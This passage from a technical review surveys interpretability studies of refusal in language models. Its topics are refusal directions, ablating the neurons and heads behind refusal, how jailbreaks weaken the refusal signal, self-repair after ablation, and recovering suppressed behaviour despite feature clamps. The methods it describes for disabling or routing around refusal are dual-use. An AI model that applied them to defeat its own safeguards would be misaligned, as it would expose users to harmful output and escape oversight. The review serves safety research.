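Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models. The categories included safety refusals, such as those for hate speech and help with crimes, and refusals of requests that were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and those for the safety categories were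 more similar to each other than to the rest.

Despite these differences, steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. With a strong push, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma stress that it is not human, while the direction for incomplete requests made it give short expressions of confusion.

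The matching refusal rates are less informative than they look, because directions have little room to differ when steering makes a model refuse almost everything. But Joad and colleagues also report a similar trade-off at weaker strengths, where refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which got Qwen-7B to refuse only 50% of the prompts it should refuse, while most of the others reached 93% or more.

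Removing directions separated them more clearly. The researchers removed one direction at a time and counted how many harmful prompts each model stopped refusing. The table shows four of the 11 categories and a mixed direction computed from prompts in all of them.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
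| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly refused | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Projecting out the mixed direction removes only one dimension, yet it ended most of these refusals. This suggests that the categories share a component, because no single projection could have had that effect if they depended on unrelated dimensions. Averaging over categories probably isolates the shared component better because the parts specific to each category partly cancel. An analysis with SAE features similarly found a small core of features common to all the categories and a long tail that appeared in only one or a few.

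The weak results for single categories are harder to interpret. Joad and colleagues also report that safety refusals collapsed when they removed a safety direction, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were unclear or beyond its abilities. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% to 14.1% in the table's first row. Still, both results suggest that a direction estimated from one kind of refusal misses part of what produces the others.

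### The fail-open diagnosis

Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models fails open, meaning that a model answers harmful requests when its refusal mechanism is disabled. They removed the difference-in-means direction from four models and tested each on 200 harmful prompts. The rate of harmful answers rose sharply in all four, so any other refusal directions these models had were not enough to keep them safe.

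Removing one direction can disable refusal even in a model that has several independent refusal directions. Representational independence means only that one direction stays at its usual strength when researchers remove another. A useful backup needs this independence, but it must also be strong enough to produce a refusal without the removed direction. A model could have five independent contributions to refusal and still comply after losing the largest, because the other four are too weak together to produce a refusal.

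The result also depends on the choice of direction, since removing a well-chosen one is enough but removing another direction related to refusal may not be. In the study by Joad and colleagues, the general safety direction separated refused from answered prompts and resembled the one Arditi and colleagues used, yet they reported only a small effect from removing it.

Coalson and Hong then measured the same direction under six kinds of jailbreak, from automatically optimised text to human-written role-play and persuasion. All six weakened it, by up to 83% compared with plain harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong conclude that suppressing this direction is part of how these attacks succeed, and propose training models to refuse through several independent directions instead.

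The ablation and jailbreak measurements are consistent, but they don't show that jailbreaks work by lowering the direction. Removing the direction completely leads to compliance, but a partial reduction might not be enough. The direction might also partly reflect the coming refusal rather than cause it, in which case every successful jailbreak would lower it, however the attack worked. A stronger test would restore the direction to its normal level during each attack and check whether the refusal came back.

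### Removing the components behind refusal

A direction shows what is in the residual stream but not which components put it there. Two studies from 2026 removed the components themselves, and their results seem to disagree.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, searched Qwen3-4B for neurons that affect how a reply to a harmful request begins. They measured the gap between the model's average score for opening words typical of refusals, such as "Sorry", and its average score for those typical of compliance, such as "Sure". They then altered key words in each prompt slightly and recorded how every neuron's activation changed. A neuron's importance was

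I = c·Δa

where Δa is the change in its activation and c measures how strongly its output pushes the gap up or down. Multiplying the two picks out neurons that both respond to the harmful words and influence the opening of the reply.

The 50 highest-ranked neurons, out of 350,208, were all in the last seven layers. Removing them shrank the gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 56.6% on 200 new ones. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Judged only by its opening words, the model could appear to have lost most of its safety.

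In the full replies to 520 harmful requests, removing the 50 neurons changed the form of the reply in 80% of cases but produced only three harmful answers, each with a disclaimer. In 57% of cases the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. The 50 neurons therefore seem to control the wording of a refusal, while something else keeps the model from helping. Liu and colleagues attribute the warnings to knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training on ordinary text, and found that the warnings persisted even after they removed 500 neurons.

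In the same study, however, removing the top 50 neurons switched the model from refusal to compliance on 12 of 14 prompts. That test generated only 60 tokens per reply, so it may have counted warnings as compliance because they lacked a refusal phrase. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the finding of almost no harmful answers, which would be more secure if another group repeated it.

Refusal also seems partly separate for different harms. When the researchers repeated the search with prompts about suicide, the new top 50 shared only 66% of its neurons with the general set and lacked that set's most important neuron. Removing the general set made the model firmer on prompts about suicide, changing its reply from unclear to a refusal on 7 of 17. Results also varied between models, with the same method reducing the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and having no effect in Gemma-2-9B.

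Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, found much greater dependence on a few components. They describe a refusal circuit with three parts:

- Detection heads pay more attention to a harmful word, such as "bomb", than to a harmless word in the same place.
- Safety neurons write along the refusal direction while the model composes its reply, and so strengthen the signal.
- Refusal heads also write along that direction, and help turn the signal into the words of a refusal.

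Chu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked 1% of these components and measured how often each model gave a safe reply to harmful requests with an optimised string attached. The rate fell from 75% to 2% in Llama 3 and from 55% to 19% in Qwen3, but only from 54% to 40% in Llama 2. They conclude that the components are not redundant.

The data support a narrower claim because these safety rates were not compared with rates after random removals. A separate test did find that removing random components barely affected the refusal heads' output. The attack had also weakened the model before any components were removed. This is like removing A in the earlier two-unit example on a prompt that has already disabled B. The output changes, but B might have been a working backup on an ordinary prompt.

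The two studies mostly fit together once we account for what each team removed and tested. Liu and colleagues removed neurons near the end of the network and tested the model with plain requests. Chu and colleagues removed parts of the whole chain, including the attention heads that detect harmful words, and tested the model under attack. A model may still decline to help after losing its stock refusal phrases, but stop refusing when it loses the signal that a request is harmful.

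Another experiment by Chu and colleagues suggests some redundancy upstream of the refusal heads. They copied only the detection heads' output between a harmful prompt and a matching harmless one, then measured the effect on the refusal heads. In five of the six models, copying the harmless output into the harmful run closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the difference between the two runs. Copying the harmful output into the harmless run closed 39.4% to 70.6%.

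The detection heads are therefore effective at triggering the refusal signal but less essential to it, as we would expect if the refusal heads also receive the signal from elsewhere. Llama 3 was again unusual, with figures of 0.7% and 18.2%. Chu and colleagues suggest that its path from detection to refusal is more diffuse or partly bypasses these heads. Other research on attention heads has likewise identified two non-overlapping sets of safety heads.

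### Whether jailbreaks have the same effect inside the model

If refusal has several parts, different jailbreaks could disable different ones. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts built from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would succeed. On attack methods seen in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate in three of the five models and at least 70% accurate in the other two.

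Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful jailbreak methods and held out one at a time. Average accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70% and often worse than chance. Only a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning gave consistently better results. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt, with no universal jailbreak feature.

A probe could do well on familiar attacks and poorly on new ones even if all the attacks disabled refusal in the same way. Success rates varied widely between methods, from a median of 26% to over 90% for the best one in the Mistral model. A probe could therefore predict whether a familiar attack would succeed by detecting the method and using its usual success rate, which would not help with a new method.

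That probably isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers used the probes to push a model's activations towards predicted success, the rate of harmful answers nearly doubled. So the features found with the probes do affect behaviour, though perhaps they aren't the ones every attack uses.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found evidence that different types of jailbreak change a model's activations in partly similar ways. They studied 25 types in four models. For each effective type, they computed a vector by averaging the difference between the activations for a request with the jailbreak and for the same request without it. Most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6.

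When one of these vectors was subtracted while the model wrote its reply, the success rate of attacks that had previously worked fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model, averaged over all types of attack. With a random vector of the same length, the success rate fell only to between 57% and 71%. Even the vector derived from attacks that add optimised nonsense strings stopped attacks written in ordinary language.

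Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests had the opposite effect. In Vicuna 13B, for example, the vector from the nonsense strings produced harmful answers to 79% of test requests, compared with 3% for a random vector.

The transfer test shows that the vectors have a shared effect, but not necessarily that the jailbreaks work in the same way. Subtracting any of the vectors may simply push the model towards refusal, and Joad and colleagues found that such a push can also make models refuse harmless requests. Because the test used only successful jailbreaks, it cannot show whether subtracting a vector gives a general push towards refusal or corrects the particular fault that each attack caused.

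Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks share a mechanism, making the request look less harmful to the model. Successful jailbreaks lowered activation along a harmfulness direction in most models, but the size of the drop did not match how often an attack succeeded. Hiding the request among poetry-writing tasks produced one of the largest drops, yet it succeeded only 33% of the time in Vicuna 13B. Giving Qwen 14B a villainous persona reduced the signal less and succeeded 97% of the time. A weaker harmfulness signal may therefore contribute to many attacks without explaining how any of them succeeds.

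### How both findings can be true

Ball and colleagues compared jailbreaks with plain requests, which brings out what jailbreaks have in common, whereas Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. If failed jailbreaks also weaken the refusal signal, but not enough, that shared change is of limited use for distinguishing them from successful ones.

The geometry allows for both results. Suppose each jailbreak vector is the sum of a shared part c and a part s that is specific to one type of attack. If the specific parts are orthogonal to c and to each other, and all have the same length, the cosine similarity between two jailbreak vectors is

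|c|² / (|c|² + |s|²)

A similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range that Ball and colleagues found, means that the part two attack vectors share is as long as the part specific to each. Subtracting one attack's vector during another attack reverses the shared part, which may be enough to restore refusal. A probe, however, can rely on the parts specific to the attacks it was trained on, which an unseen attack lacks.

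Requests in languages with relatively little text available for training are a useful example. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model refuses when its refusal signal is above 1. The signal equals the amount of harm the model detects, minus 1.4 if the prompt contains a role-play framing.

| Request | Harm detected | Role-play framing | Refusal signal | Signal after subtracting the role-play vector |
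|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 2.0 | No | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Role-play in English | 2.0 | Yes | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Less-resourced language | 0.5 | No | 0.5 | 1.9 |

Both attacks bring the signal below 1, but for different reasons. The model still detects harm in the role-play prompt, but the role-play interferes with a later step, while the model barely detects harm in the translated request. Subtracting the role-play vector adds 1.4 to the signal and restores refusal in both cases. A probe trained to detect role-play would miss the translated request, which contains no role-play.

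Evidence on language-based attacks is more limited and comes from languages with plenty of training text. In one attack tested by Ball and colleagues, the prompt contained a harmful question in English and requested the answer in Italian. In the MPT 7B model, subtracting this attack's vector reduced the average success rate of all the attacks tested to 7%, compared with 71% for a random vector. At least one language-based attack therefore shares a component with the others.

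Language and refusal can also interact inside a model. Liu and colleagues added a direction that switches Qwen3-4B's replies from English to Chinese. At moderate strength, this widened the gap by which opening words that refuse outscored those that comply, but at a higher strength it cut the gap by about half. This experiment measured only those scores, so it does not show that the model became more likely to give harmful answers.

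A translated request could get through because the model fails to detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but still doesn't refuse. Ball and colleagues discuss the second possibility, drawing on Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation. It could happen if the model understands a language well enough to detect harm but has learned to refuse mainly in English.

Activation patching could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would copy the detection heads' output from the English version of a request into the run on the translated version, aligning the positions of the harmful words. If the model then refused, poor detection was probably why it had complied with the translation. If it still complied, and the translated run already contained a strong harm signal before patching, the failure would be at a later stage of processing.

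Improving detection in the new language would fix the failure on the translated request in the table, but it would not help against the role-play attack, where detection was already working.

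## Whether later components make up for an ablated one

The change in behaviour after removing neurons or attention heads can understate what they did, although researchers usually treat it as a measure of their role. Each later layer receives a different residual stream and may produce a different output. If those differences push the model's output back towards its original value, a block can partly fail within a single run, without further training or a change to the prompt.

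### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component can raise a token's score directly, by writing something to the residual stream that the model's last step converts into a higher score, or indirectly, by writing something that later components use. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates these routes by measuring two effects of removing a component. The direct effect is the change in the score when the experimenter holds every other component at its original output. The total effect is the change when later components run normally on the altered stream.

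Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between them:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the removed component's direct effect

Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the score of the correct next word, and removing the head lowers the score by only 0.6. Self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, so later components made up for 70% of the loss. If the score had dropped by 3.0, self-repair would be −1.0. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the head.

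The same 70% can come from two very different networks:

| | Head | Later component before removal | Score before | Later component after removal | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Brake | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

In the backup network, an idle component starts to contribute when the head is removed. In the brake network, a later component had been cancelling most of the head's contribution, and it stops because there is nothing left to cancel. The score falls by 0.6 in both networks. If the output is harmful whenever the score exceeds 0.5, removing the head ends the harm in the brake network but not in the backup network. We can't tell from a repair percentage alone whether blocking a component would prevent the harm.

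### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" to complete the earlier sentence about Mary and John at the store. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Removing all three did surprisingly little damage, because eight other heads, called backup name movers, then wrote the name more strongly.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. With every head in place, the right name outscored the wrong one by 2.57. Removing the name movers reduced this lead only to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group alone, as we would expect if the two can stand in for each other.

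Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output on each of 15 other prompts, and recorded how the direct effect of every later layer changed.

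They had expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since removal might also break later layers. For most layers it was smaller. In their examples, removing an attention layer led one later attention layer to contribute much more, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. In a separate effect, the late MLP layers, which ordinarily lower the score of the model's top-ranked next token, lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was removed.

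These two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. The Chinchilla figure therefore includes both backup and reduced suppression, in proportions that changed with depth. Attention layers did more of the compensating after ablations early in the network. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP layers that had stopped pushing the score down. The 70% figure is not an estimate of how much of a behaviour typically survives a block.

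The result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, though dropout might still strengthen self-repair in models trained with it. McGrath and colleagues found this puzzling, because some of the model's capacity seems to go to handling damage that never occurs in use. They conjecture that training may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can compensate for the loss.

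### Two mechanisms, and a noisy result

Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads instead of whole layers, on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They tested models from several families, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. Removing a head in the later layers often lowered the score of the correct next token by less than the head's direct effect. This happened even in Pythia-1B's last layer, which has no attention or MLP layer after it to compensate.

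The only remaining candidate there is LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model reads it. LayerNorm divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. If L is the token's original score, d is the change in the head's direct effect, and S′ is the factor after the ablation, then

change in the score = (S/S′ − 1)·L + (S/S′)·d

A useful head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing the head reduces the stream's norm. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one, S/S′, is 1.02. The new score is (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scaling has made up for 38% of the loss, even though no other component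 has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, on the 2% of tokens where the head matters most. They capped each measurement between 0 and 100% and treat the result as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measure of its size. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair rather than of the direct effect. Rescaling also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing its output with output from unrelated text shrank the scaling factor on 91% of these tokens, while setting the output to zero shrank it on all of them.

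The other mechanism is the brake in the table, which Rushing and Nanda traced to individual neurons. They call it anti-erasure because a neuron that normally erases part of what an earlier head wrote stops erasing when that head is ablated. A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the strongest neuron made up for at least 10% of a particular head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

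However, different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was, on more than 16% of the tokens examined, among the ten that contributed most to the repair. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer shift slightly after an ablation, in ways that mostly cancel out.

They call self-repair imperfect because the score usually still drops, and noisy because the amount of repair varies widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the next token better without the head. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all of this. Because of this variation, a developer's block could work on average and still fail on particular prompts.

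Rushing and Nanda also offer a tentative explanation of backup heads, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers each slightly improve a draft answer in the residual stream. Several heads may be able to do the same task, but once an early one has done it, the later ones contribute less. In support, they note that the backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text. The backups also began copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. A backup may therefore be an ordinary head whose task an earlier head has usually done. However, later components did not seem to make up for ablated induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, so the hypothesis doesn't fit every case.

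### A search for hidden backups

A developer who wants to block a behaviour would like to find its backups in advance. This is difficult if a backup does nothing until another component is gone, because on the intact model it looks exactly like an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues prove that no score can tell the two apart if it uses only the component's own activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore tests each component twice:

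1. Choose a primary set, the components already known to support the behaviour.
2. Remove one other component from the intact model and record how the scores of all possible next tokens change.
3. Remove the primary set, then remove the same component as well, and record the further change.
4. Repeat for every other component and rank them by how much their effect grew.

In symbols, the growth for a component u and primary set S is

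growth(u) = E(change from removing u when S is gone) − E(change from removing u alone)

E measures the size of a change. If vᵢ is the change in token i's score and pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gave that token, then

E = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², averaged over prompts,

where v̄ is the average of the v's weighted by the p's. Changes to likely tokens count for more, and adding the same amount to every score counts for nothing because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A component that matters equally in both conditions gets a growth of zero, however important it is. The method needs no list of correct answers, but it does need a primary set.

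Gong and colleagues used the method to rank GPT-2 small's other 141 heads as backups for its three name movers. It ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model and 77% for the best score computed after removing the name movers. When they instead removed three unrelated heads whose removal did similar damage, the method's figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance, so the method was detecting something specific to the name movers. Holding LayerNorm's scaling fixed raised the method's figure to 98%, which rules out rescaling as the source of the result.

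A high rank does not prove that a head makes up for the removed ones, so the researchers removed the name movers again while holding chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model. Holding the eight documented backups fixed lowered the right name's lead by a further 0.57. Holding the method's top eight heads fixed lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied a lot. This shows that changes in the selected heads were supporting the answer.

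The evidence beyond this is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested whether the top eight do the same job as the documented backups by removing each group together with the name movers and comparing the results. The right name's lead differed by 0.99, which they call a close match, but the difference for a random eight was only a little larger, at 1.24. The method's advantage was clearer in the model's full set of next-token probabilities.

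They also checked the ranking against directly measured repair in 12 further tests on four kinds of mechanism. The two agreed in 11 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In eight other models, the heads the method selected completed a circuit better than random heads in all eight, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five. The method works well where researchers already knew the backups, but there is only modest evidence that it can find unknown ones.

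### Whether apparent repair is a response

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that other components usually don't react when one is removed, although the word "repair" suggests that they do. They weakened a component gradually, because deleting it compares only two states of the model and so can't distinguish a component that switches on after the loss from one whose contribution always depended on the deleted part.

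Their task was to judge statements as true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. If a is a core neuron's activation on one statement, a′ is its activation on the partner and m is the midpoint between them, the experiment sets the activation to

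m − (λ/2)(a′ − a)

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal activation. At λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the activation that belongs to the other statement. At each of several settings of λ, the researchers measured how much other components contributed to the verdict. A component that switches on after a loss should stay flat until some point and then rise. A component with a fixed connection to the core should follow a straight line:

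E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the component's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is the strength of the connection between them. When γ is negative, the component contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

In the self-repair case of the earlier two-unit example, B rose from 0.6 to 1.2 when A fell from 1.5 to 0. The fixed rule B = 1.2 − 0.4A gives the same numbers. Under this rule, B would also rise slightly if A weakened slightly, so the rise doesn't require a mechanism that detects a failure.

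Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had slopes that were reliably different from zero: 52 opposed the core's signal and 16 strengthened it. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the verdict score by 2.1 in the intact model. Based on the fitted lines, it would lower the score by only about 0.4 without the core's signal, so most of the apparent repair comes from later components suppressing the score less. The models showed the same behaviour before instruction training, which suggests that it comes from pretraining.

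The lines, fitted at three settings, also explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two intermediate settings. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this is better evidence that the response is smooth than that it is linear. A curve fitted the intermediate results better, and the response levelled off when they pushed the core beyond a full swap. Because the measurements are averages over hundreds of prompts, a switch that flips at a different point on each prompt could look smooth. The data are therefore stronger evidence against a threshold shared by all prompts than against switching altogether. The high proportion of counterweights may not hold for the rest of the network, because the researchers chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

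### Which earlier findings survive

The effect of removing a component can still understate what it contributed. Anti-erasure also still holds, and it fits the new account well because a neuron that cancels a fixed share of a head's signal is a counterweight to that head.

The backup heads are harder to classify. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-2 small, using two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they could test showed a linear relationship, all with negative slopes. Five of those seven were backup name movers, with small slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to suppress the word the model is about to predict.

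These results are compatible with the rise that Gong and colleagues measured. A counterweight opposes the core's signal but not necessarily the answer, and the backups as a group already favoured the right name before the ablation. The idea that the backups were dormant and then switched on looks doubtful. Gong and colleagues also used a stronger ablation. They removed all three name movers and found that the backups' response grew with each one removed, whereas Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover intact.

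LayerNorm rescaling remains a possible explanation for repair after ordinary ablations, which delete a component. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked in three of the four models, but their experiment replaces a signal instead of deleting it, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream. They accept that rescaling is a real effect when researchers delete components.

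Some of the noise may come from the ablation methods. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average moves it a different distance on each prompt, relative to the gap between the two statements. In the true-or-false task, using the average sometimes moved a core neuron much farther than a full swap would. This is a plausible source of the variation Rushing and Nanda saw, though Ahmad and colleagues did not reanalyse those data. They also did not test the attention layers in Chinchilla or rule out components that activate only after an ablation.

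If blocking A leaves B at 1.2 and the threshold is 1, the harmful output returns whether B switched on in response or was always connected to A. But a developer could discover a fixed connection more easily beforehand, by weakening A slightly, watching B, and estimating what a full block would do. A true switch would stay hidden until A was gone. A developer can also get a partial warning from the weights. In the four models, how closely a component's input weights matched the core's output predicted which connections were strong, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82, but not whether they helped or opposed the verdict.

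### A behaviour with no strong backup

Later components don't always compensate for an ablated one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* searched for a spare circuit after deleting the first. It used pairs such as "The victim was examined by the", which should be followed by a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which should be followed by a thing. The original circuit took up 1.7% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and roughly 7% to 13% in the other three models.

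Most of those connections were not essential. Removing the 20 most important ones left less than a tenth of the model's normal distinction between the two sentences, while removing other groups of 20 did no comparable damage. If later components had made up for the loss, more of the distinction should have survived. When the researchers searched for a spare circuit, they found no strong backup, whether they had deleted only these 20 connections or the whole circuit.

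One possible reason is where the damage occurred. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the most important in the circuit, and that layer seems to prepare information about the verb that later layers use. Later heads can hardly replace that information if it never reaches them, whereas the name movers sit near the end of the network, and the heads after them still have the information needed to choose a name. This would also fit the Chinchilla results, in which removing early layers had large total effects.

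The choice of examples may also have made the search less likely to find a backup. The search used only sentences where the model made the distinction correctly and by a clear margin. Earlier work on questions that combine two facts found alternative circuits less often when a model was confident.

### From names and facts to harmful outputs

None of these studies measured compensation for a harmful behaviour. They tested names, facts, true-or-false verdicts, repeated sequences, the distinction between people and things, and ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether their account explains partial recovery after interventions on refusal or unlearning. Qwen3-4B still withheld help after 50 refusal neurons were removed, but this does not establish that later components compensated, because the remaining safeguard may have been active before the removal.

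Most of the measurements also cover a single next token, whereas a harmful answer may run to hundreds, and partial repair could have different effects over that length. If an ablation lowers the score of the right word but leaves it ahead of every other word, a model that always picks the top word will write the same text as before. If the model samples its words, small losses can add up. A model with a 95% chance of getting each of 100 essential words right would get all of them right only 0.6% of the time. Useful instructions can usually survive a few changed words, so these examples are no substitute for testing full answers.

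The freezing experiment by Gong and colleagues could be adapted to test whether later components restore a harmful output. Researchers would block a component on harmful requests and measure how often the model gives an accurate harmful answer. They would then run the blocked model on the same harmful text twice, once with later components free to change and once with them held at their outputs from before the block, and compare the scores the model gives that text. Using the same text would let them match the outputs token by token. If the scores were higher when the later components could change, those changes would be helping to restore the harmful output. When a behaviour returns despite a clamp on an SAE feature, the same comparison could help show whether later components compensated or the clamp was too weak.

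## Whether suppressing a feature ends the behaviour

If clamping an SAE feature stops an answer, the feature has a causal effect on that answer, but the model may still be able to produce it another way. Cui and colleagues test for this with a method they call post-intervention recovery. They keep the features clamped, search for a small change elsewhere in the residual stream, and check whether the suppressed behaviour returns while the clamped features stay near their clamped values.

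### Searching with the clamp on

The search starts from the residual stream h just after the clamp and adds a vector δ, so the model continues from h + δ. It cannot change the model's weights, lift the clamp or move it to other features. The researchers also had to stop the search from turning a clamped feature back on. The SAE's encoder computes each feature's value along one direction w, so adding δ doesn't change that value if w·δ = 0. A limit on the length of δ keeps the search from overwriting the whole stream.

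The condition on w is exact for a clamp at one layer. With clamps at several layers, a change at an early layer also changes the outputs of later layers, which can shift the features clamped there. For that case, the researchers used an approximation that holds only for small changes, then measured how far the clamped features had drifted.

The recovery rate counts only valid flips, the examples where the model shows the behaviour without the clamp and stops showing it with the clamp. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, a clamp suppresses 20 of those answers, and the search restores 15. The recovery rate is 75%. Counting the 80 answers that the clamp did not suppress would raise it to 95%, although the search did not restore them. Including questions that the model got wrong without the clamp would also distort the rate, since they had no correct answer to restore.

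Valid flips are therefore the right denominator for asking whether a suppressed behaviour can come back. But by definition they exclude cases where the model rerouted unaided. They leave out the 80 answers that survived, some of which may have done so because another route was already active.

### Results in four settings

| Setting | What the clamp suppressed | Valid flips recovered |
|---|---|---|
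| Probe targets | A probe's detection of a text's class | 74.9% |
| Biology questions | The correct multiple-choice answer | 90 of 91 |
| GPT-2 name task | The right name's lead over the wrong one | 37 of 37 |
| Refusal steering | Answering a harmful request | 23 of 24 |

In the probe setting, the search recovered 81.9% of flips when it was free to disturb the clamped features and 74.9% when it had to avoid them. The restriction had a much larger effect on the share of flips recovered without any clamped feature becoming active again, which rose from 10.3% to 68.0%. This is good evidence that the information can return without those features, but not that the model would act on it.

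The biology clamp was an unlearning method meant to suppress hazardous knowledge. The researchers put each question's four answers in all 24 possible orders and kept only questions that the unclamped model got right in every order, which excludes questions it got right by favouring one letter. The restricted search restored 90 of 91 suppressed answers with no measured drift in the clamped features. Each order counts as a separate answer, so the 91 answers could come from far fewer questions.

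In the name task about Mary and John, the search restored the right name in all 37 cases, with or without the restriction. Under the restriction, only 1.6% of the clamped features became active again.

In the refusal test, the clamp instead turns up features associated with refusal, so that Gemma-2B refuses harmful requests it would otherwise answer. The clamped model refused 203 of 520 requests, but the unclamped model had already refused or given a safety warning on 179 of these, which left 24 valid flips. The search ended the refusal in 23 of the 24 (95.8%, 95% confidence interval 79.8% to 99.3%).

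A clamp can end a refusal without restoring the harmful answer. Only 15 of the 24 replies resembled the unclamped model's answer, and only 12 did by a stricter standard. On a second set of requests, all 43 refusals ended, but only 19 replies resembled the original. The gap between ending refusals and restoring answers grew when more features were clamped. With five features clamped, 15 of 17 replies resembled the original, but with 61 clamped, only 8 of 64 did, although none of the 64 counted as a refusal. These two figures come from different requests, and the test for what counted as suppressed was looser for the larger clamps. Still, clamping that many features seems to damage the model, whose replies can then count as non-refusals even when they are of little use.

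### The part of the stream that the SAE misses

Researchers call the part of the stream that an SAE fails to reconstruct the SAE residual, or sometimes dark matter. Cui and colleagues found that recovery from refusal ran mainly through this unexplained part. They passed the stream through the SAE with and without δ. The difference between the two reconstructions was the part of δ that the SAE captures, and the rest of δ was the unexplained part. They then added each part back separately with the clamp still on.

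| Part of the change added back | Refusals ended, of 24 | Replies like the original, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 23 | 15 |
| Unexplained by the SAE | 23 | 14 |
| SAE features outside the clamp | 2 | 1 |
| Clamped features | 0 | 0 |

The last row partly addresses a weakness in the refusal test. The clamped features drifted by an average of 13% of their clamped level, nearly all of it downward, towards weaker refusal, so recovery might have come from a partly weakened block. The replay makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the shifts in the clamped features never ended a refusal on their own, though they may have helped in combination with the rest of δ.

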